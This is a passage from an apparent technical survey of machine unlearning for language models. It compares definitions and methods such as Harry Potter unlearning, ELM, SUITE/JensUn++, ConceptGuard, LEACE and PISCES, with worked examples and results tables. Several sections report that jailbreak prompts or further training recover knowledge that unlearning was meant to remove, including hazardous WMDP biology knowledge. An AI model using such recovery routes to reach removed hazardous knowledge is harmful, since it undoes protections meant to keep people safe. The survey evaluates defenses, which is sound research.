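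One of the measures it covers is total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the average of any score from 0 to 1. After 80 random deletions in the example, the remaining data is at a distance of about 0.20 from the data to keep, so a fixed model's accuracy would differ by at most about 20 percentage points between the two. The remaining data is about 0.79 from the unwanted data, but this means only that some score has averages that far apart. Pandey and Kulkarni interpret this second distance as guaranteeing increased loss on the unwanted domain, yet the model an operator trains might do equally well on the remaining data and the unwanted data.

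The two papers' results also appear to conflict on when selective removal helps. Allouah and colleagues found the largest savings when the distributions were close, while under Pandey and Kulkarni's bounds, selective removal is better only when the distributions are far enough apart and the operator deletes at least about half of the unwanted samples. This is probably because the bounds assume that every remaining unwanted example is as far away as the furthest one. That assumption makes selective removal look worse than it is when the operator has deleted few examples, and the bounds don't contradict the measured savings.

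### Someone still has to supply the distributions

Neither definition refers to the complete concept set, which helps when nobody can list that set. An auditor with a representative sample of unwanted documents could estimate how far a dataset is from them. But the deletion procedures start with examples that someone has already labeled as unwanted or worth keeping, and Pandey and Kulkarni acknowledge that this labeling may be difficult.

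In the experiment on toxic comments, Allouah and colleagues put every comment without one of the five swear words into the data to keep. A comment with a misspelled swear word would therefore belong to $p_2$, and the limit $\varepsilon$ would help protect it from deletion. Similarly, if an operator's sample of Spiderman images contains only film stills, photographs of children in Spiderman costumes become part of what the edited data should resemble.

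If the labels cover the whole dataset, they already define a retrained reference, which corresponds to complete deletion (the last row of the first table). The new framework then allows partial deletion and measures how far it falls short, which is useful when deletion takes a lot of resources. But the operator still has to decide how much of a shortfall is acceptable. In the simulation with means of 0 and 0.5, the operator met the halfway target with 82% of the unwanted examples still in the dataset, which somebody who had asked a company to delete her photographs would probably not accept.

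The measured distance also depends on how the operator models the data. After 80 deletions, 20 of the remaining 120 numbers are unwanted. If the operator models the data as a mixture of the two original distributions, the mixture's density is at least one-sixth of $p_1$ everywhere, so its divergence from the unwanted data can't exceed $\ln 6$, or about 1.79. Fitting a single normal curve gave 3.125. That curve smooths over the 20 unwanted numbers clustered around 0, but a more flexible model could learn the cluster.

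Even an accurately measured distance may not limit what a model can do. Suppose a model learns to answer questions $x$ with answers $y$. Allouah and colleagues prove that a predictor $h$ that fits the edited data perfectly has an extra loss on the unwanted data of

$$\mathcal{L}(h; p_1) - \mathcal{L}(h_1; p_1) = \mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{1,X} \,\|\, p_X),$$

where $h_1$ is the best predictor for the unwanted data. The last term compares only the questions, so the extra loss can be zero however large $\alpha$ is.

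For example, an operator might want a model to forget addition with large numbers but keep addition with small ones. Deleting large-number problems until they make up one in a thousand raises the divergence from the unwanted data to $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9. But the answers still follow the same rule, so a predictor that fits the remaining data perfectly adds large numbers as well as before.

A real model might learn to add large numbers from the small-number problems alone. GPT-3.5 made a comparable inference when it identified City 50337 as Paris from its distances to other cities. If $p_1$ consists of documents that state the city's identity, deleting them all moves the training set as far from $p_1$ as deletion can, but leaves in place all the distances that reveal the answer.

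## Replacement targets defined on what the model answers

Some researchers define forgetting by the model's answers, because shifting the training data away from a concept doesn't determine what the trained model will say about it. These definitions don't require a complete list of training documents, but someone has to decide what a model that has forgotten the concept should say.

Suppose someone asks a company to make its model forget Harry Potter, and a user then asks the model who Harry's two best friends are. The model could make up two names, decline to answer, answer as someone who had never read the novels might, or name Ron and Hermione because the question is harmless. Each of these responses is correct under at least one proposed target.

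### A model that never read the books

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) still took the retrained model as their ideal. They wanted to approximate what Llama2-7b, a language model from Meta, would have been like without the Harry Potter novels in its training data. Training Llama2-7b had taken more than 184,000 GPU-hours, and their method took about one. For each token in the novels, they tried to work out what a model that hadn't read them would predict next, which they called the generic prediction.

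Gradient ascent doesn't produce generic predictions. If a character in the novels says "My name is Harry", penalizing "Harry" mostly damages the model's ability to predict how people introduce themselves. And if a sentence about Harry's best friends continues with "Ron", penalizing that word makes "Hermione" the most likely continuation.

Eldan and Russinovich instead trained a copy of the model further on the novels, which made its predictions more specific to Harry Potter. A model gives every possible next token a score, and words whose scores rise in the copy probably have something to do with the books. If $v_{\text{orig}}$ and $v_{\text{copy}}$ are the two models' scores, the generic scores are

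$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{orig}} - \alpha \max(0,\; v_{\text{copy}} - v_{\text{orig}}),$$

with $\alpha = 5$ in their experiments. In an invented example, the text says that Harry went back to class, where he saw someone. The original model gives "Ron" a score of 10 and "his" a score of 7, while the copy gives them 11 and 7. The generic score for "Ron" is 10 − 5 × 1 = 5, so "his" becomes the top prediction.

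The formula fails if the extra training lowers the score of a word from the books. For example, the copy may have learned that Harry is looking for Hermione in a certain scene. Its score for "Ron" then falls, and the formula leaves "Ron" as the top prediction. To deal with such cases, Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the novels, with a generic substitute for each, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They translated the novels with this dictionary and used the original model's predictions on the translated text as the starting point for the formula. They then fine-tuned the model to make the resulting predictions on the untranslated text.

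GPT-4 graded the model's completions of 300 prompts for familiarity with the Harry Potter novels. The familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while scores on general tests dropped by at most about three percentage points. When asked who Harry Potter is, the model described him as a British actor, writer and director.

It is less clear which retrained model Eldan and Russinovich were imitating. A model trained without the novels would still have read encyclopedia articles, film reviews and fan sites, so it would know about Hogwarts. They say that forgetting the Wikipedia article would be an unwanted side effect. But their text for unlearning also included a million tokens of invented discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about the books, and they list it as a leak when the model names Hogwarts among famous fictional schools. Their tests therefore partly measure whether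 the model has forgotten the whole franchise, although their stated target is a model trained without the books.

### What later tests found

Eldan and Russinovich released the model and invited others to look for remaining knowledge. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) confirmed part of their result. The unlearned model was still less familiar with Harry Potter than the original model when the prompts were translated into Spanish and Russian, although the original model also did badly in those languages. Jailbreak prompts modestly raised the unlearned model's familiarity, as did including the opening lines of the first novel in the prompt.

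When Lynch and colleagues asked trivia questions, however, the model did slightly better than the original on short answers and nearly as well when choosing between two answers. They suspect that the familiarity score makes the method look more effective than it is, because a high score requires names and terms from the novels, which the training had specifically taught the model to avoid. The model had also lost familiarity with subjects it was not meant to forget, including English mythology. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) likewise describes removing Harry Potter from a language model as "harder than reported" in its subtitle.

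Good trivia scores are strong evidence that the model hadn't forgotten the franchise, but weaker evidence that it differs from a model trained without the novels, which might have learned much of the same trivia elsewhere. Nobody trained that model, so we don't know how many questions it would answer correctly.

### Facts in a knowledge graph

*Concept Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yamashita, Miura and colleagues, 2024) defined forgetting on a knowledge graph instead of by comparison with a retrained model. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) made this definition precise by describing a concept as an entity plus every fact in the model's knowledge that mentions it. If the entity is Harry Potter, the set $U$ of these facts contains triples such as (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort).

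Let $M(x)$ be the model's response to a prompt $x$, and let $g$ be a procedure that extracts all the triples stated in a text. The model has forgotten the concept if, for every prompt $x$ and every triple $u$ in $U$,

$$u \notin g(x) \;\Rightarrow\; u \notin g(x + M(x)),$$

where $x + M(x)$ is the prompt followed by the response. In other words, the conversation must not end up containing a fact about Harry that the user didn't supply. If a user asks who defeated Voldemort and the model answers "Harry Potter", the question and answer together state a forbidden triple. A user who says that Harry defeated Voldemort can still discuss it with the model. The definition thus exempts the case that Shumailov and colleagues raised, in which a user puts the removed knowledge back through the prompt.

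This is a stricter standard than retraining in one respect, because even a lucky guess violates it, and a model trained without any Harry Potter text would sometimes guess correctly between two options. But the standard is very lenient about what the model outputs instead of the right answer. Refusals, false answers, gibberish and empty outputs all satisfy the formula. It also doesn't require the model to keep any other knowledge, which Yamashita and colleagues test separately.

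The choice of entity determines which facts the model can still give. If the entity is the character Harry Potter, the model may still say that Hermione's cat is called Crookshanks, since that fact doesn't mention Harry. An operator who wanted the model to forget the cat too would have to name the whole series as the target and decide which other entities belong to it.

Nobody can test every possible prompt, so Yamashita and colleagues check two kinds: prompts that describe the entity, where the model must not name it, and prompts that name the entity, where the model must not fill in a fact about it. Their method has the original model write descriptions of the target, and repeatedly asks the model for triples about it as unlearning proceeds. It uses gradient ascent or NPO to make these descriptions and triples less likely.

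They tried this on 30 real people with Wikipedia entries. The table gives results for Mistral-7B, counting only questions that the original model answered correctly. In-context unlearning changes the prompt but not the model's parameters.

| Method | Names the target | States facts about the target | Names other people | States facts about others | General tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62.2 |
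| In-context unlearning | 22.6% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 84.4% | 59.8 |
| Gradient ascent on Wikipedia text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.3% | 12.4% | 45.0 |
| NPO on Wikipedia text | 0.0% | 1.1% | 11.2% | 31.4% | 57.1 |
| Concept Unlearning with NPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.9% | 84.5% | 59.9 |

The new method kept far more knowledge of other people than the two that trained on Wikipedia text. The figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Yamashita and colleagues tried several lengths of training for each person and reported the best result.

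The triples the model generated covered only 38% of the facts it had learned about the targets, yet it stopped producing any of the tested facts, so forgetting must have spread to facts that no triple listed. Prompting for each type of relation separately raised coverage to 88%, and this more complete list did less damage to the model's knowledge of other people.

Yamashita and colleagues restrict the definition to facts that fit into a single triple. The definition covers where Harry Potter went to school but not how to write in Rowling's style. They leave procedural knowledge, such as how to make a bomb, to future work.

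### What a novice would write

A style or a field of expertise can't easily be broken down into triples, but a language model can often recognize it. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) uses this ability to define the target. Its method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), compares how the original model continues a text under two descriptions of the writer, one as an expert in the subject ($c_-$) and one as a novice who knows nothing about it ($c_+$).

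If a passage is much more probable under the expert description, the model in effect classifies it as showing knowledge of the subject. ELM makes such passages less likely. For each next token $x_t$ after the text $x_{<t}$, the target probability is

$$P_{\text{new}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left( \frac{P(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{P(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t})} \right)^{\eta},$$

where $P$ is the original model and $\eta$ sets the strength of the change. The symbol $\propto$ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1.

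With invented numbers, suppose that only two words can follow "Harry's best friend is":

| Next word | Original model | As an expert | As a novice | Target, $\eta = 1$ | Target, $\eta = 2$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Ron" | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| "a" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

For $\eta = 1$, "Ron" gets a weight of 0.80 × 0.30/0.90 ≈ 0.27 and "a" gets 0.20 × 0.70/0.10 = 1.4. Rescaling these weights gives probabilities of 0.16 and 0.84. The target at $\eta = 2$ makes "Ron" much less likely than even the novice would. It exaggerates the difference between novice and expert, so it needn't resemble any real reader or retrained model.

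Gandikota and colleagues fine-tune a small set of added parameters so that the model matches this distribution on text about the subject and its original distribution on other text. For smaller models, they also train on passages sampled from the target distribution, because otherwise the model tends to produce gibberish.

Gandikota and colleagues used 3,000 short extracts from the novels to make Llama-2-7B Chat forget Harry Potter. The original model answered 66.4% of their four-option questions correctly, where guessing would score 25%. Eldan and Russinovich's model scored 58.6%, a model trained with RMU scored 51.0%, and ELM scored 38.3%. ELM lowered the score on a broad test of general knowledge from 47.0% to 45.3%. Gandikota and colleagues note that a more thorough search for settings might have improved the RMU result.

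Most of the experiments used the hazardous biology and computer security questions in WMDP. Llama3-70B's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 82.4% to about 33%. A control experiment on a smaller model replaced the novice–expert target with random scores. Biology accuracy then fell from 64.4% to only 57.9%, compared with 29.7% for the real target, so the choice of target mattered for biology. In computer security, random scores worked nearly as well as the real target.

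These tests show that ELM removes correct answers, but they don't measure whether the model answers as a novice would. Some answers are fluent but make little sense. One model, when asked how two families of viruses differ, suggested that alphaviruses might be "alpha dominant". ELM also degraded knowledge close to the target, and Gandikota and colleagues warn that the method could create a false sense of security if harmful knowledge survived undetected.

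The operator doesn't have to list the facts about Harry Potter, but the result depends on what the original model associates with a novice. Most people who haven't read the novels still know that Harry is a wizard. An operator who describes the writer as "a casual fan" will get a different target from one who writes "someone who has never heard of Harry Potter", and the method doesn't determine which description fits the request.

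### How far forgetting and remembering should spread

Whatever the model should say instead, an operator has to decide which questions the change applies to. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out that the facts to forget form a short list, but the model must forget them however the question is worded. The facts to keep include everything else the model knows, which nobody can list. A model can fail by revealing a fact when someone rephrases the question, or by losing knowledge that only resembles the target.

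Their benchmark and training set, SUITE, covers four topics: the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic, they fix a list of 25 facts and ask about each fact in three ways. A direct question names the topic and asks for the fact, a reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic, and an indirect question requires several steps of reasoning and never names the topic. Each question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if no variant gets the model to reveal it.

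The questions about what to keep fall into several groups. If we adapted SUITE to the plot of the Harry Potter novels, they might look like this:

| Type of question | SUITE's example for the Challenger disaster | A possible version for Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|
| Closely related fact | The year of the shuttle's first flight | The year the first novel came out |
| Similar topic | The Columbia disaster | The plot of *The Hobbit* |
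| Same form, different subject | How many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 meters | Which house Romeo belongs to |
| Same word, different meaning | The depth of the ocean trench called Challenger Deep | What a potter makes |
| General knowledge | The year of Julius Caesar's assassination | The same |

Peleg and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget the Challenger disaster, using two different training sets. The narrow set contained only direct questions about the disaster and questions on related topics that the model should still answer. The full set added reverse questions and the other groups of questions that the model should still answer. The next table gives results on SUITE's test questions. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the facts to keep, and PDU treats the balance between forgetting and keeping as a constrained optimization problem.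 JensUn is an earlier method from the same research group, and JensUn++ is its successor.

| Method | Facts revealed, narrow training | Facts revealed, full training | Other questions correct, narrow training | Other questions correct, full training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| GradDiff | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
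| PDU | 92% | 36% | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1% | 50.5% |

After narrow training with RMU, the model revealed only one of the 25 facts when asked directly, but all 25 across the three types. Better training data improved forgetting for every other method, and it usually improved retention of other knowledge too, except with NPO. Peleg and colleagues conclude that unlearning is ill-defined unless someone specifies the boundary in this much detail. They accept that SUITE may also have blind spots.

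This is the problem of choosing a forget set, applied to questions instead of documents. It is easier with questions because a person can write down 25 facts about Harry Potter without searching billions of web pages, though two people might still write different lists.

### Why the model should decline

Peleg and colleagues also specify what the model should say about a forgotten fact. They asked models that had unlearned Spears's conservatorship about the defining media image of her 2007 crisis. One answered with a leaked sex tape and another with allegations of child abuse, but the correct answer was that she shaved her head. They consider such inventions ethically and legally unacceptable, and gibberish only slightly better.

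JensUn++ therefore trains the model to reply, "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." This wording is based on the original model's replies to questions about things that don't exist, so it resembles how the model normally expresses ignorance. JensUn++ also trains the model to break off an answer it has begun, so that a reply starting "Ron Weasley and" continues with the refusal. For questions the model should still answer, the target is the original model's next-token distribution.

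In both cases, the method measures the distance to the target with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For distributions $p$ and $q$ with average $m = (p+q)/2$, this is

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m).$$

It can never exceed $\ln 2$, so no single token can contribute an unlimited loss, as it can in gradient ascent.

When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had to forget all four topics one after another, JensUn++ lowered the share of facts the model revealed from 95% to 3%, and none of its replies were gibberish. With JensUn, the model revealed 14% of the facts, and 77% of its replies were gibberish. JensUn++ still caused some forgetting outside the intended boundary, even though that boundary was carefully drawn. The average score on questions the model should still answer fell only from 53.2% to 51.6%, but the score on the most closely related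 facts fell from 44.0% to 38.7%. A second model lost more than nine points on those facts.

### Keeping the legitimate uses

SUITE assumes that a fact is either on the list or off it. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) argues that safety often requires separating harmful and harmless uses of the same knowledge instead. A model should be able to explain how a phishing email works to someone who wants to recognize one, but it should not write one for a fraudster. Deleting everything about phishing from the training data would remove both abilities. On this view, a model retrained without the concept would be the wrong target even if someone could train it.

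A publisher might see Harry Potter in the same way. It would object to a model that reproduces chapters of the novels, but it might be glad of one that helps a student write an essay about them. (ConceptGuard itself doesn't cover copyright.)

The benchmark has 2,583 pairs of examples on 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity and disinformation. Each pair consists of a harmful response, from an existing collection written by GPT-3.5, and a harmless use of the same concept, written by GPT-5. Kale and Harris fine-tuned models on both halves and then tried to make them unlearn the harmful half. Another language model rated the harmfulness of the answers to harmful questions and the helpfulness of the answers to harmless ones. The contextual separation for a concept $c$ is

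$$\mathrm{Sep}(c) = \mathrm{Help}(c) - \mathrm{Harm}(c).$$

The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. SimNPO is a variant of NPO, and UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of unwanted tokens.

| Model | Harm | Help | Separation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before any fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
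| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless half, plus refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The last row shows a retrained reference of the kind used in TOFU, which beat every unlearning method by a wide margin. This model retains the concepts, which appeared in both the harmless half it was trained on and its pretraining data. Here, the requester gets what they want from retraining without particular uses of a concept, but wouldn't get it from retraining without the concept altogether.

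A single separation score can fail to reveal an unsafe model, since 0.9 − 0.5 and 0.5 − 0.1 both equal 0.4. Kale and Harris acknowledge that the questions closely follow the training examples, and that the two halves come from different language models, so a model might tell them apart by style. They also left out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, for which a requester might prefer to lose some legitimate uses.

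The concepts a model separated well depended more on the model than on the unlearning method. Automation was among the three best concepts for three of the four methods on a small Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama. So an operator can't assume that a method that worked for one concept on one model will work for another concept or another model.

### When is it enough that the model doesn't answer?

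A common objection to all these targets is that they measure output suppression, and ConceptGuard's results support it well. The model trained on refusals reached a higher separation than any unlearning method, although, as Kale and Harris point out, the test doesn't show whether that model lacks the harmful ability or only suppresses it. Peleg and colleagues hope that indirect questions and paraphrases can distinguish forgetting from suppression, but a model that refused thoroughly enough would pass them all. Much of the knowledge remained in the Harry Potter model. Lynch and colleagues could read the answers to easy trivia questions from its internal activity as accurately as from the original model's, and further training on about a tenth of the novels restored most of its familiarity with them. Some methods leave less behind, and the same kind of internal test recovered little of the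 hazardous knowledge from ELM's models.

Yoon and colleagues accept suppression where exposure is the only concern. That may be the case for a publisher worried about a chatbot reciting its novels, as long as the company running the chatbot keeps the model on its own servers and users can only send it prompts. The right evidence for such a request is how the model answers a wide range of hostile questions. SUITE comes close to this kind of test, and when Peleg and colleagues added role-playing prompts and questions in French and Spanish, the share of facts revealed rose by no more than two percentage points.

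Instructing a model in the prompt is a simpler way to prevent disclosure, but it worked less well than training in the two studies that tried it. Telling Llama-2 to behave as if it didn't know Harry Potter reduced its familiarity with the series less than Eldan and Russinovich's training had, and in-context unlearning left Mistral-7B stating 80% of the facts about the unlearning targets.

Suppression isn't enough if an author objects to the use of her novels in training, or if people can download the model and train it further, as they can with the Harry Potter model. Even a requester who cares only about the model's answers may mind which answer replaces the true one. Calling a fictional wizard a British actor does no harm, but a made-up scandal about a real person could be worse than the fact it replaced, and it would count as a success under Concept Unlearning's formula.

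The final table shows how a model should answer three prompts about Harry Potter under each target. It assumes that Concept Unlearning targets the character, that SUITE's 25 facts include Harry's friends but not the cat, and that ConceptGuard's harmful use is reproducing the novels.

| Target | "Who are Harry's two best friends?" | "What is Hermione's cat called?" | "Summarize the first novel for a review" | Who sets the boundary |
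|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the novels | Probably Ron and Hermione, learned from other pages | Crookshanks, if other pages taught it | Whatever other pages support | Whoever selects the documents |
| Generic predictions | Two plausible names | A plausible name | A generic story | The compilers of the text and dictionary |
| Concept Unlearning | Anything but the true names | Crookshanks is allowed | No facts about Harry | Whoever chooses the entity |
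| Erasure of Language Memory | A novice's reply | A novice's reply | A novice's attempt | The original model, given two descriptions of a writer |
| SUITE with JensUn++ | A refusal | Crookshanks | Nothing that reveals a listed fact | Whoever lists the facts |
| ConceptGuard | Ron and Hermione | Crookshanks | An accurate summary | Whoever decides which uses are harmful |

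## Replacement targets defined on internal representations and on relearning

For models that people can download and train further, researchers have proposed targets that go beyond the models' answers. One is that nobody can read the concept from the model's internal activity, and another is that the parameters carrying the concept are gone. A third is that the model relearns the concept no faster than a model that never had it would learn it.

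None of these targets is defined using a forget set. We can check whether they actually avoid the need for a retrained reference by asking whether a model trained from scratch without any Harry Potter text would meet them.

### A concept that no linear predictor can find

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Researchers train a probe, a small separate predictor, to read some property of the text from these numbers. The simplest probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a weight and add up the results.

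Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when linear probes must fail. Let $X$ be the activations and $Z$ a label, such as whether a passage is about Harry Potter. A linear predictor has the form $b + Vx$. The activations linearly guard the label if, for every convex loss function, such as squared error, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.

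Linear guardedness turns out to be equivalent to a simple condition,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = 0$$

for every component of the activations and of the label. In other words, the average activations must be the same for passages with and without the label. The proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's expected loss can't be lower than it would be if we replaced each passage's activations with the average for its label. If the averages are equal, nothing remains to tell the passages apart.

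The method itself, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), meets this condition while changing the activations as little as possible on average:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the label, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling.

In an invented example, four equally common passages have two activations each:

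| Passage | About Harry Potter? | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Yes | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | Yes | (1, −2) | (0, −2) |
| 3 | No | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | No | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

Before the edit, the first activation alone identifies the Harry Potter passages. The second doesn't correlate with the label or with the first activation, so LEACE sets the first to its mean of zero and leaves the second unchanged. After the edit, both kinds of passage average (0, 0).

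If the label is 1 for Harry Potter and 0 otherwise, the linear predictor $0.5 + wx_2$ has an expected squared error of $0.25 + 2.5w^2$. The error is smallest at $w = 0$, where the predictor always guesses 0.5. But the nonlinear predictor $(x_2^2 - 1)/3$ gives exactly 1 for the two Harry Potter passages and 0 for the others.

The guarantee applies to loss, not accuracy. Someone who answers "Harry Potter" whenever $x_2$ exceeds a hand-picked threshold of 1.5 gets three of the four passages right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which measures how often a score ranks an example with the label above one without it.

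Belrose and colleagues developed LEACE for fairness and interpretability, and tested it by erasing broad properties of text. On short biographies, it reduced the accuracy of linear probes for a person's gender to chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model did much more damage, raising its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random directions instead left the loss at 0.69.

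### What complete erasure costs

To guard against every possible predictor, the edited activations $\tilde{X}$ must share no information with the label. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) writes this as $I(\tilde{X}; Z) = 0$, where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Random numbers would satisfy the definition, so the paper also asks how much of the original activations can survive. The limit is

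$$I(\tilde{X}; X) \le H(X \mid Z),$$

where the right-hand side is the uncertainty about the activations that remains once we know the label.

Identifying one of the four passages takes two bits, and the label accounts for one of them, so perfect erasure can preserve at most one bit. An edit that keeps only the sign of the second activation reaches this limit. It still separates passage 1 from passage 2 and passage 3 from passage 4, but each sign occurs equally often with both labels.

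The example works because each kind of passage has two equally likely sets of activations, so the edit can pair them one to one. When the two groups' probabilities don't match, perfect erasure is still possible but loses more information. The theory also assumes a finite set of possible activations, each occurring with only one label. In the paper's tests on synthetic data, LEACE preserved a lot of information but leaked the concept, while earlier nonlinear methods hid the concept better but lost much of the other information.

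Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical method can both preserve useful information and prevent every nonlinear predictor from recovering a concept. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form.

Later work has had more success with particular properties. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tried to hide gender in biographies and race in social media posts. On versions of the language model BERT fine-tuned for the main task, the best earlier methods left the accuracy of nonlinear probes 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. Obliviator, which directly reduces a nonlinear measure of dependence, brought it close to chance.

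The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the model. With activations from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, hiding gender only mildly reduced accuracy on professions, provided the method could use the profession labels. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off may reflect how a particular model learned to connect two properties, rather than a link between them in the world. Their evidence doesn't extend to facts or fictional universes, and testing a finite set of probes can't rule out that a better probe would recover the hidden property.

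### Why a retrained model could fail

A model trained without any Harry Potter text would probably fail this target if the label is a passage's topic. A page about Hogwarts contains unusual names, spells and a boarding school, and a model can represent those features without knowing the story. Similarly, the models trained without medical tokens could still recognize medical text.

Erasing the topic would therefore remove something that retraining leaves in place, and a developer might need it to teach the model to decline questions on that topic.

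A probe for the answers is a better test. For example, it could try to tell true statements about the plot from false ones. Erasure of Language Memory used internal tests for this sort of knowledge. A model trained without the novels or anything written about them should reveal little beyond what a good guesser could infer. But the probe might still beat chance, because other fantasy novels may make the true answer more plausible than the false ones. The evaluator therefore needs to know how well a probe would do on a model that had never read about Harry Potter.

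### Comparing the original model with the unlearned one

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measure what remains by comparing activations before and after unlearning. Let $B$ be the original model's activations, $U$ the unlearned model's, and $Z$ a label for whether an example was in the forget set. The information in the original activations splits into two parts:

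$$I(Z; B) = \text{unlearned knowledge} + \text{residual knowledge}.$$

Information about the label is residual knowledge if both the original and the unlearned model's activations contain it, and unlearned knowledge if only the original's do. To estimate the residual part, Goel and colleagues train a linear probe on each model's final layer and train the two probes to agree. The estimate is a lower bound, so a high value is evidence that unlearning failed, but a low value doesn't prove that it worked.

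The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU's invented authors. Forget quality is higher when a model's answers are closer to those of the retrained reference.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge, bits | Residual knowledge, bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
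| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retraining | 1.00 | Not given | 0.002 |

SimNPO and RMU score almost the same on forget quality, but SimNPO leaves nearly twice as much residual knowledge. The residual knowledge measure also helps predict how easily further training reverses the unlearning. Across three model families, the correlation between the two was 0.60 to 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a membership inference attack.

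The number of bits is less reliable than the ranking. All the methods start from the same original model, so unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to the same total in every row, but the total is 0.63 for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU.

The retrained model passes this audit easily, which Goel and colleagues take as validating the measure. But TOFU's forgotten authors differ from its remaining authors only in the details GPT-4 invented for them. If the forget set were all the text about Harry Potter, the original and retrained models could probably both recognize the topic, and the audit would count that ability as residual knowledge. Goel and colleagues studied only whether examples belonged to the forget set in fine-tuned models.

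### Removing the parameters that carry a concept

An edit to activations disappears if someone runs the model without it. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, change the parameters instead. Their method, PISCES, works on the part of each layer called the MLP, which earlier research had linked to the recall of facts. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of stored vectors,

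$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i,$$

where the weights $a_i$ depend on the text and the vectors $v_i$ are parameters. A single stored vector often mixes several concepts, so deleting whole vectors would do unnecessary damage. PISCES separates them in four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations into simpler components, supplies a list of features.
2. An automated search finds features that strongly raise or lower the probability of words related to the concept, and a person checks the list.
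3. The method selects the stored vectors that contain these features most strongly.
4. It sets the features in those vectors to zero or a negative value, then rebuilds the vectors and puts them back into the model.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested PISCES on eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, guns, golf and uranium. For each concept they asked 50 open questions, along with questions about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. They then removed the answers from text about the concept, trained each edited model on that text, and asked the questions again.

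The scores below are percentages of the unedited model's score. MEMIT is an earlier method for editing individual facts.

| Model and method | Questions about the concept | Similar subjects | General knowledge | Concept, after further training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Erasure of Language Memory | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
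| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Erasure of Language Memory | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
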